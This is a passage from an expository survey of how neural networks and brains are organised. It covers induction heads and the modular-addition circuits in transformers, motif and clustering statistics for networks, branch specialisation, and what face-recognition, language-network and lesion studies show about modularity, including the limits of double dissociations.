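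If this account is right, the weights should show two patterns. The second head's query-key product, combined with the first head's output-value product, should give high scores to matching tokens, and the second head's output-value product should raise each token's own score. The team found both patterns, which they measured through the matrices' eigenvalues. These are usually positive when a matrix copies, although positive eigenvalues do not prove that it does. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, so remembered phrases could not explain their behaviour.

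### When induction heads form, and how much they explain

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how induction heads develop during training, along with in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, it improved abruptly early in training, in the same short period in which the induction heads formed, and the loss curve has a visible bump at that point. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such change.

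Induction heads and in-context learning could develop at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let each key include information from the previous token, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. Both then appeared at a different point in training, and one-layer models acquired them too.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the strength of its evidence by model size. It rates the evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, where the researchers could also remove individual heads. For large models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was only correlational, and the paper rates it as medium. The paper also proposes that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size, including cases where the repeated pattern is similar but not identical.

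That larger claim has not held up well for one important kind of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Removing the function-vector heads reduced this kind of learning more than removing the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, so induction may still matter as a step in their development.

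Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, considered the evidence for induction heads robust but noted that researchers knew relatively little about how they emerge. Controlled training has partly explained why they appear so suddenly. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, according to rules that differ between sequences. The best strategy is to predict the next token from what has tended to follow the current one earlier in the sequence. The models first treat all tokens as equally likely, then predict whichever tokens have been common in the sequence, and then switch rapidly to the best strategy. The simpler strategy appears to delay learning of the better one.

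### Addition on a circle

Researchers have almost completely described the algorithm that one trained transformer uses for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

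The network places each number on a circle. It stores a number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

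Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The last step needs no further multiplication of inputs, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store. When c is the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of 113, the angle is a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1. For every other c it is below 1. With a single frequency the difference can be tiny, since the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. They all agree on the right answer, but each has different near misses. Arithmetic modulo 7 shows the effect on a small scale. Here a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2:

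| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone puts the right answer ahead by 0.38, and the two together put it ahead by 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

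Measurements from several parts of the network support this account. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the weights from the MLP neurons to the answers with less than 0.55% error. The predicted cosine or sine of w(a+b) explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in activity along each direction. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

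They then removed the key frequencies, and the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies instead slightly improved its performance. The first result alone shows only that the key frequencies were necessary, but the second indicates that almost everything else was dispensable.

Because the team knew the circuit, they could track how it developed. Throughout training, they measured how well the network performed with only the key frequencies and how badly it performed without them. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network first memorised its training pairs, then built the general circuit while keeping the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped in the final stage, when the training procedure's penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a circuit formed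 suddenly.

Most of the MLP neurons deal with only one frequency, so they fall into groups by frequency. The groups all contribute to the same answer, so they are not functional modules.

### Different circuits for the same task

Modular addition is also the best-studied test of universality, the claim that different networks learn analogous features and circuits. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar small networks on the same task and found that some learned a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called the algorithm described above the Clock.

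A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the positions of a and b instead of adding their angles. The average is the point halfway along the straight line between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a−b. When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and carries little information, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. The Clock does not have this problem. Networks that had to give both inputs equal attention learned the Pizza, while networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and some ran both in parallel. Because both algorithms represent the numbers on a circle, researchers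 also have to check whether the output depends on a−b to tell which one a network uses.

This counts against the strong form of universality, which holds that a task determines the algorithm a network learns. Weaker forms have more support. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines the same kind of periodic features in two-layer networks without attention, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds them in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one at a time. However, the number of frequencies varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks with a single hidden layer and no attention used every available frequency (56 for addition modulo 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

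Whether these count as the same solution depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that a single abstract algorithm covers the variants. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to related tasks, such as combining permutations, and found mixed evidence. The networks all used mechanisms from one family, but which ones a particular network learned was arbitrary. The details matter for predicting how a model will fail, because the Clock and the Pizza perform poorly on different inputs. A circuit found in one model is a useful guess about the next, but researchers still have to test it there.

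### Why large models are harder to read

The hand-written curve detector had about 50,000 parameters, and large language models have billions. Even InceptionV1, a small network by current standards, is only partly understood. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists explaining the whole network as remaining work. More labour alone would not be enough to explain a large model, because superposition means that many of its weights connect neurons with several unrelated meanings.

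The mathematics that makes attention readable also stops working in ordinary models, because they contain MLP layers. Once the attention proportions are fixed, attention heads only multiply and add, so the effect of one head feeding another is a product of their matrices. MLP layers can't be reduced to a fixed product in this way, since whether a ReLU neuron is active, and therefore what effect its weights have, depends on the text the model is processing. In full-sized language models, MLP layers usually hold most of the parameters.

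Even without MLP layers, a large model has too many routes from input to output to examine individually. In each layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all. A model with two layers of 12 heads therefore has 13 × 13, or 169, routes, which is few enough to examine. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers of 96 heads, so its number of routes has more than 190 digits. Most of these routes presumably contribute almost nothing, but the weights alone do not show which ones matter for a given text.

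Researchers also had a good idea of what to look for in the small cases. Curves can be rotated and numbers on a clock face wrap around, and these symmetries suggested ways of organising the weights that made the patterns visible. Nanda and colleagues expressed every matrix in terms of sines and cosines and saw that only a few frequencies mattered. Nobody knows an equivalent formula in advance for most of what a language model does, such as keeping track of who is speaking in a story.

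## Statistical patterns in wiring: motifs and clusters

Researchers who can't follow every connection in a large network can still look for patterns in its wiring. Some look for small arrangements of connections that recur unusually often, and others look for groups of units that connect mostly to each other. Both have to compare what they find with what would occur by chance, because any large network contains some patterns and groups by accident.

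### Network motifs

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, defined a motif as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. To randomise a network, one repeatedly picks two connections, say A→B and C→D, and swaps their ends to get A→D and C→B. Every unit keeps its degrees, meaning its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. This matters because a unit with very many connections takes part in many patterns however the rest of the network is arranged. A z-score then expresses how unusual the real count is:

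Z = (real count − average randomised count) / standard deviation of the randomised counts

The best-known motif is the feed-forward loop, in which A connects to C both directly and through B. In a map of the worm's wiring with 252 neurons and 509 connections, Milo and colleagues counted 125 feed-forward loops. Randomised versions of the map had 90 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The z-score, calculated from unrounded values, is 3.7. A four-neuron pattern, in which A reaches D through both B and C, occurred 227 times, compared with an expected 35.

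Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected in 2004 that this comparison ignores distance. Neurons connect more often to their neighbours, so three neurons close together will often all connect, whatever they compute. An artificial network whose connections depended only on distance had similar motifs. The worm's wiring is not random, but its motifs may partly reflect where its cells are.

A feed-forward loop can also do more than one job. Suppose a signal takes one time step to cross a connection, and C fires only if A and B were both active one step earlier. If A fires for a single step, B fires one step later, when A has stopped, so C stays silent. C responds only if A is active for at least two steps, so the loop filters out brief signals. Now suppose that A alone can excite C, while B inhibits C. When A switches on and stays on, C fires for one step and then stops, so the loop detects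 the start of a signal. The two loops have the same wiring diagram if the diagram does not show which connections are inhibitory.

In *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted two- and three-neuron patterns across the fly's brain. Only about one in 6,000 possible connections exists, yet roughly 14% of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, far more than expected by chance. About 30% of the neurons belong to a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that connect to each other more than their number of connections would predict. Some of these neurons may gather signals from many regions or send signals to them, but this is a guess based on the wiring.

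Researchers have recently applied motif counting to language models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Circuit-Motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney that counts motifs in attribution graphs. Researchers compute these graphs on a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model, a method that *Circuit Tracing* sets out. Kenney ran the tool on 99 graphs and found an excess of feed-forward loops in every one, with an average z-score of 25.7. Z-scores tend to grow with the number of connections, so this figure does not show that the pattern is stronger than in the worm.

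Influence in these graphs only runs forward through the layers, so none of the 99 graphs contained a cycle of three features, and any three features that all connect to each other must form a feed-forward loop. The excess of these loops therefore means only that features connected to the same feature tend to be connected to each other. That is a sign of clustering, and it doesn't show that the model uses the loops to filter signals or for anything else.

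### Modularity Q

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the standard measure of clustering, modularity Q, in 2004. It applies to a particular division of a network into groups:

Q = share of links inside groups − share expected by chance

Two triangles joined by a single link make a convenient example, with each triangle as a group. The network has seven links, and six of them lie inside a triangle. To find the chance level, imagine cutting every link in half and rejoining the 14 loose ends at random. Each triangle owns seven ends, or half of the total. The chance that both ends of a link fall in the first triangle is about 1/2 × 1/2, and the same goes for the second, so the expected share is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This gives:

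Q = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36

Moving one of the two bridging units into the other group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six units in one group gives 0. In a real network nobody knows the groups in advance, so a program tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest Q.

A network can have a high Q without having distinct groups. A ring of 100 units, each linked only to its two neighbours, has no clusters. Yet dividing it into ten arcs of ten units leaves 90 of the 100 links inside an arc, and the expected share is 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1, so Q is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Researchers therefore compare Q with its value in randomised networks, as they do for motifs.

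Q can also miss small groups in large networks, a problem that Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy described in 2007. If ten triangles form a ring, with one link between each triangle and the next, treating every triangle as a group gives a Q of 0.65. Merging neighbouring triangles into pairs gives 0.675, so the program would report five groups instead of the ten triangles.

In 2010, Raj Kumar Pan and colleagues found groups of densely connected neurons in the worm. Neither short wiring nor short signal paths could fully explain these groups. Studies of the human brain have to use regions instead of neurons. In 2008, Patric Hagmann and colleagues divided the cortex of five people into 998 regions and estimated the nerve fibres between them from brain scans. They found six modules, four of which lay mostly within one hemisphere. David Meunier and colleagues (2009) linked more than 1,800 regions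 in 18 people according to how closely their activity rose and fell together. The regions formed five large modules that divided into smaller ones, and the divisions in different people had an average similarity of 0.63, where 1 means identical.

Of the two human studies, only Hagmann's estimated physical wiring, so his modules are evidence of structural modularity. Meunier's links are correlations, and two regions can be correlated because a third drives both. Neuroscientists often call groups of correlated regions "functional modules", but the correlations don't show that damage to one group would spare the functions of the others.

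### Clusters in trained networks

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for clusters in artificial networks that classify images. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, ignoring the weight's sign. In convolutional networks, a point stood for a neuron together with all its copies across the image. They sorted the neurons into 12 clusters using spectral clustering, which gives neurons coordinates so that strongly connected ones tend to lie close together, then groups nearby neurons.

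Daniel Filan and his colleagues scored the result with a measure called n-cut instead of Q. For each cluster, one divides the total strength of the links that leave it by the total strength of the links attached to its neurons, counting internal links twice because both ends are inside. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions over all clusters, and lower values mean clearer clusters. For the two triangles it is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

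The researchers then shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 times per network, and clustered the results again. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights, including how many are zero, but destroys their arrangement. The team had pruned the networks below by setting 90% of their weights to zero in the last phase of training. Some had also trained with dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons at each step.

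| Network and images | n-cut when trained | Average n-cut when shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, colour photographs | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

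Training therefore often produces clusters, but some trained networks were much less clustered than their own shuffled versions. Each of six larger networks that other researchers had trained on the ImageNet photograph collection was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, though sometimes by a small margin. ResNet-50, for instance, had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with a shuffled average of 4.185.

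The clusters are also far from separate. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the proportion of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. That proportion is about 86% in an untrained fully connected network, 74% after training and pruning, and 70% when dropout is added to the training. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

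Another difficulty is that different sets of weights can compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its activation by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change exactly. In the XOR network from the first section, h1 could become ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2), with the XOR output changed to 0.1·h1 − 2·h2, and the network would still give the same result for every input. But h1's links to the inputs would be ten times stronger and its link to the output ten times weaker, so a clustering program would be more likely to group h1 with the inputs.

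Filan and colleagues rewarded networks during training for being clusterable. Rescaling a network's neurons could have increased this reward without making the network more modular, so they fixed the overall size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights. With this constraint and pruning, the reward lowered the average n-cut of small networks from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

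### Branch specialisation

Some networks have groups built into their design. A branch is a sequence of layers that, for part of the network, receives no input from the layers beside it. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had two branches in its first two layers because its designers needed to split the work between two processors. After training, one branch contained black-and-white edge detectors and the other contained colour detectors. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, report that the same division between edges and colour appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, use other designs with two early branches, or train on a different collection of photographs.

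Most layers of InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, have four branches of different sizes. In the layer called mixed3a, the smallest branch contains 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine of the layer's detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. If the neurons had been assigned to branches at random, the first detector would have had a 32/256 chance of being in this branch, the second a 31/255 chance, and so on. Multiplying the nine fractions gives about 1 in 400 million. In the next layer, mixed3b, all 30 curve-related features are in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons. The odds against that happening by chance are more than 10²⁰ to 1.

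These odds are somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the categories only after noticing the groups while browsing neurons. Related features may also need the same inputs, in which case their positions are not independent. Even so, the grouping is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation. The specialised branches use 5×5 filters, while the others use 3×3 or 1×1 filters, and a larger window might suit curves better. Voss and colleagues point out that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent and contain fairly similar features at the same scale, so if filter size alone decided where features went, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors. Neither does. Filter size therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have contributed. AlexNet is cleaner evidence because its two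 early branches used filters of the same size.

Voss's team also asked whether branches create these groups or merely make existing ones visible. They used versions of InceptionV1 whose first two layers had no branches, and applied a singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between those layers. This calculation finds the main patterns of strong connections between neurons. The largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to separate neurons by frequency, or how fine a texture they respond to. Both patterns appeared in a network trained on ImageNet and in one trained on photographs of places.

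The second pattern suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. To test this, the team trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialised in fine black-and-white detail, one in medium and mostly black-and-white detail, one in medium-scale colour and one in coarse colour. This result comes from only one network, but it supports the idea that branches follow divisions that the weights would contain even without branches.

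### Whether clusters have functions

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested clusters of neurons whose functions nobody knew, whereas the researchers who studied branch specialisation already knew what their neurons detected. They clustered the neurons either by weights or by how similarly they responded to images, then split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Both clustering methods gave similar results.

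First they removed each group and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Clusters were unusually often among the most important groups, but in 13 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method, removing the typical cluster reduced accuracy less than removing a random group did on average.

Hod and colleagues then tested whether each cluster had a single function. If a cluster recognised dogs, removing it should reduce accuracy on dogs much more than on other classes. In all 20 combinations, removing a cluster harmed accuracy more evenly across classes, on average, than removing a random group. However, a single artificial image could usually activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. They recommend the method for finding groups worth studying, since it does not identify what a group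 does.

Learning can produce clusters even when a task has no sensible sub-tasks for them to perform, which makes it harder still to infer a function from a cluster. Filan's team trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions, by about as much as the networks trained on handwritten digits. Networks that could not learn the labels of a larger random set showed no such effect.

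Researchers also can't assume that a network with separate functions has a separate cluster for each. Training networks on a mix of handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines did not make them more clusterable than training them on the lines alone. A program that sorts whole neurons into groups would also miss functions that share neurons but use different subspaces. To establish that two clusters have separate functions, researchers need a double dissociation.

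## Evidence from brain damage, imaging and recording

Neurologists learn how the human brain is organised by comparing the abilities patients lose with those they keep after a stroke or injury destroys part of it. One of the clearest double dissociations they have found is between recognising faces and recognising objects, where some patients lose the first ability but keep the second and others show the reverse.

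### Face recognition

People with prosopagnosia have trouble recognising faces, sometimes even those of their own family, although they can see well enough. Some still recognise objects. In 1993 Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, WJ, who developed prosopagnosia after strokes and then took up sheep farming. He learned to recognise many of his sheep, and in memory tests he did better with sheep's faces than with human ones. His case makes it less likely that people with prosopagnosia struggle with faces only because a face has to be told apart from thousands of similar ones, while a chair only has to be recognised as a chair.

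Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann described the reverse case in 1997. After a head injury, a man known as CK had great difficulty reading and recognising objects, yet he recognised upright faces as well as healthy people did. When he looked at a portrait by Arcimboldo, who painted faces made of fruit and vegetables, he saw the face but not the vegetables. He was much worse than healthy people at recognising upside-down faces, which suggests that the system he still had for recognising faces works only when they are in their usual arrangement.

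Lesions can show that face recognition needs some part of the brain, but they are often too large to show exactly which part. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates neural activity from changes in blood oxygen, locates activity more precisely. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used it to find a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to common objects in 12 of 15 people. In tests with new pictures, the patch also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands. It became known as the fusiform face area. According to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*, about half of the people in Kanwisher's study had it only in the right hemisphere.

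An area can be active while someone looks at a face without contributing to recognition, so researchers also need to change its activity. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a small current through face-selective sites in the fusiform gyrus of a man who had electrodes there to help surgeons find the source of his epilepsy. The faces he was looking at seemed to warp, while objects changed little. When the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, nothing changed. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues stimulated similar sites in another patient, who then saw facial features on a box and a ball. The current may have affected connected areas too, but the changes in perception were immediate, so they can't result from the slow reorganisation that often follows an injury.

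Researchers still disagree about whether the area is specifically for faces. The main alternative is that it distinguishes between similar members of any category a person knows well, and almost everyone is an expert on faces. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists studies that linked expertise with cars, birds, chess or invented objects called greebles to stronger responses to them in the area. CK's case counts against this account because, after his injury, he still recognised faces but could no longer reliably tell apart the toy soldiers he had collected for years.

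*Predicting Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* describes the fusiform face area as one of three regions that form the core of a face-processing network. In 2019 Alexander Cohen and colleagues collected 44 published cases of prosopagnosia caused by lesions. Only 29 of the lesions overlapped the right fusiform face area, but all 44 lay in regions whose activity is normally correlated with activity there. Face recognition is therefore a good example of functional modularity, but the system responsible for it spans several regions.

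### The language network

A group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people read or listen to speech. In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher found that most of these areas respond little or not at all to arithmetic, music or holding information in memory. They located the areas separately in each person, because the areas' positions vary from person to person and averaging across people therefore blurs neighbouring areas together.

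Brain damage can also affect language and reasoning separately. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, who couldn't use word order to work out who had done what to whom. They could still subtract a larger number from a smaller one and solve problems with brackets, which also depend on order and structure. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues reported that, across a group of patients, damage to a network active in many kinds of demanding task predicted poor reasoning. Damage to the language areas predicted difficulty in producing words but not poor reasoning.

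Dividing the language network itself has been much harder. In 2020 Fedorenko and colleagues looked for areas that process syntax, the structure of sentences, separately from the meanings of words. In one experiment they compared responses to ordinary sentences, lists of words, grammatical sentences made of nonsense words, and lists of nonsense words. An area dedicated to syntax should respond to grammatical structure whether or not the words mean anything. They found no such area in three experiments, because every part of the network that responded to structure also responded to word meaning.

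This rules out large separate regions, but a voxel, the smallest unit of a brain image, typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two functions could use different neurons within one voxel. They could also use the same neurons but different subspaces of their activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports this arrangement for syntax and meaning in language models.

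### Mixed selectivity and brain-wide signals

Recordings from single neurons cast doubt on the idea that each part has one function, at least in some brain areas. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two pictures and their order, and then took one of two kinds of memory test. Many neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to more than one aspect of the task, and their responses often depended on particular combinations of picture, order and test.

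Such neurons can be useful because a group of them that responds to many different combinations lets a later neuron separate almost any set of situations with a weighted sum. In the XOR network, for example, the output could be a weighted sum only because h2 responded to the combination of both inputs. When the monkeys made mistakes, their neurons still carried information about which pictures they had seen, but the responses to combinations were weaker. This suggests that the monkeys needed these responses to do the task, although recordings alone can't establish it.

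The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups, recorded across almost the whole mouse brain during a single task to see how widely signals spread. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. Correct choices earned water, and wrong ones led to a burst of noise and a delay.

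The team inserted 699 probes and recorded in 279 brain areas. Software identified 621,733 sources of activity, many of which combined signals from several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses covered the 201 areas that had enough of them.

| Signal | When the team measured it | How widespread it was |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% even in visual areas |
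| Choice of direction | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons, with the largest shares in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | Readable from almost every area |
| Speed of the wheel | From 200 ms before to 1 s after movement began | Readable from 163 of 201 areas |

The first two rows count individual neurons whose activity differed when everything else about the trial was the same. The last two report whether a program could read the signal from the combined activity of an area's neurons, which is an easier test to pass. When Meshulam and colleagues pooled each area's neurons across all the mice, 104 areas distinguished left from right patches, even though so few single neurons did. The signal reached areas in sequence, arriving in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after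 42, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120.

The reward signal may reflect licking more than reward, because the mice drank the water at the same time and activity in many areas rose and fell with their licks. The choice signal has fewer alternative explanations, because it came before the wheel moved and the comparison held the patch constant. Meshulam and colleagues argue that the choice signal rules out the idea that only a few brain systems carry out a given behaviour, but recordings can't establish this. Some areas may receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere, and silencing areas with strong choice signals has sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

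Jones and Kording (2019) make this objection in general terms in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*. Neuroscientists usually want to know whether a neuron mediates behaviour, meaning that a stimulus changes the neuron's activity and this change alters what the animal does. Jones and Kording argue that most of neuroscientists' tools are unsuited to answering that question.

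### What a double dissociation can prove

Lesions test whether behaviour depends on a part of the brain, but their results need interpretation. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 to address a problem raised by Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley found that large lesions almost anywhere in the cortex disrupted a rat's ability to run a complex maze but not a simple one. This was because performance in the complex maze was easier to disrupt, not because the two mazes depended on different areas. Teuber argued that finding the reverse pattern after damage elsewhere would rule out this explanation, and he called such a double dissociation "conclusive proof" of specific functions.

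It isn't conclusive, partly because two tasks can depend on one shared resource in different ways. Suppose that performance on Task 1 collapses once most of the resource is gone, while performance on Task 2 declines steadily:

| | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 90% correct | 60% correct |
| Patient B | 30% | 20% correct | 40% correct |

If two tasks depend on a single resource, and having less of it never helps, the patient with more of it will do at least as well on both tasks. A single resource therefore can't explain a pair of patients who each beat the other on one task. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes such a pair from research on reading. Patient KT read every non-word correctly but only 47% of irregular words, while patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words. Patients CK and WJ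 are a similar pair.

Even a double dissociation can occur without a separate module for each function, as Plaut (1995) showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. One patient had read 55% of abstract words, such as "truth", and 36% of concrete ones, such as "chair", while another had read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut produced both patterns by damaging different places in an artificial network that pronounces words by way of their meanings, although no part of the network was only for concrete or only for abstract words.

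McClelland and Lupyan explain how this works in *Commentary on Thomas*. Feed-forward connections carry information from a word's spelling to its meaning, and recurrent connections pass signals among the features that represent the meaning, which helps complete a partial pattern. Concrete words have more features, so they benefit more from the recurrent connections and depend less on the feed-forward ones. Cutting feed-forward connections therefore mainly impairs the reading of abstract words, while cutting recurrent ones mainly impairs the reading of concrete words. The network is functionally modular in the weak sense that damage can affect either kind of word more than the other. However, both sets of connections contribute to reading both kinds, so neither set is a module for only concrete or only abstract words.

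Plaut also found that lesions of the same size to the same set of connections could have different effects, depending on which individual connections were cut. Some produced the opposite of the usual deficit. This is a problem for studies of individual patients, because neurologists tend to publish the most striking cases. Juola and Plunkett (2000) make a similar argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, where they interpret another network's apparent double dissociations as the two ends of an ordinary bell curve of results.

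John Bullinaria replies that his disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology, because Plaut's two sets of connections already do different jobs. When Bullinaria and Nick Chater damaged networks with a single, fully shared hidden layer, they found only single dissociations, as long as the networks were large enough. In very small networks, one neuron can act as a module by itself. The larger networks lost irregular words before regular ones, because learning one regular word helps a network with others. Learning "dint" improves its performance on "tint", while learning "pint" makes it worse. But Bullinaria reports one exception. Damage to a fully shared network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, so researchers have to match words for frequency before they infer separate modules.

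In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Martin Davies (2010) argues more broadly that neuropsychologists infer modules as the best explanation of the evidence, just as other scientists infer explanations in their own fields. A network like Plaut's adds a competing explanation, which researchers must compare with the modular one. The comparison also depends on assumptions about the brain, such as that damage removes components without creating new ones and that all healthy people share the same basic organisation.

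By this standard, the case for a face system is stronger than the case for separate concrete and abstract word systems. Most people have a face-selective patch in a similar place, and patients see distorted faces when researchers stimulate it. Cases as clear as CK's are rare, and an unusual lesion in a shared network might explain one of them, but a shared-network account would also have to explain the patch and the distortions.

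### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and used a simulation that reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated the start-up of three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the processor's behaviours.

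Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled each transistor in a processor in turn and checked whether three games still ran. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 were each necessary for only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need when it starts, but a researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

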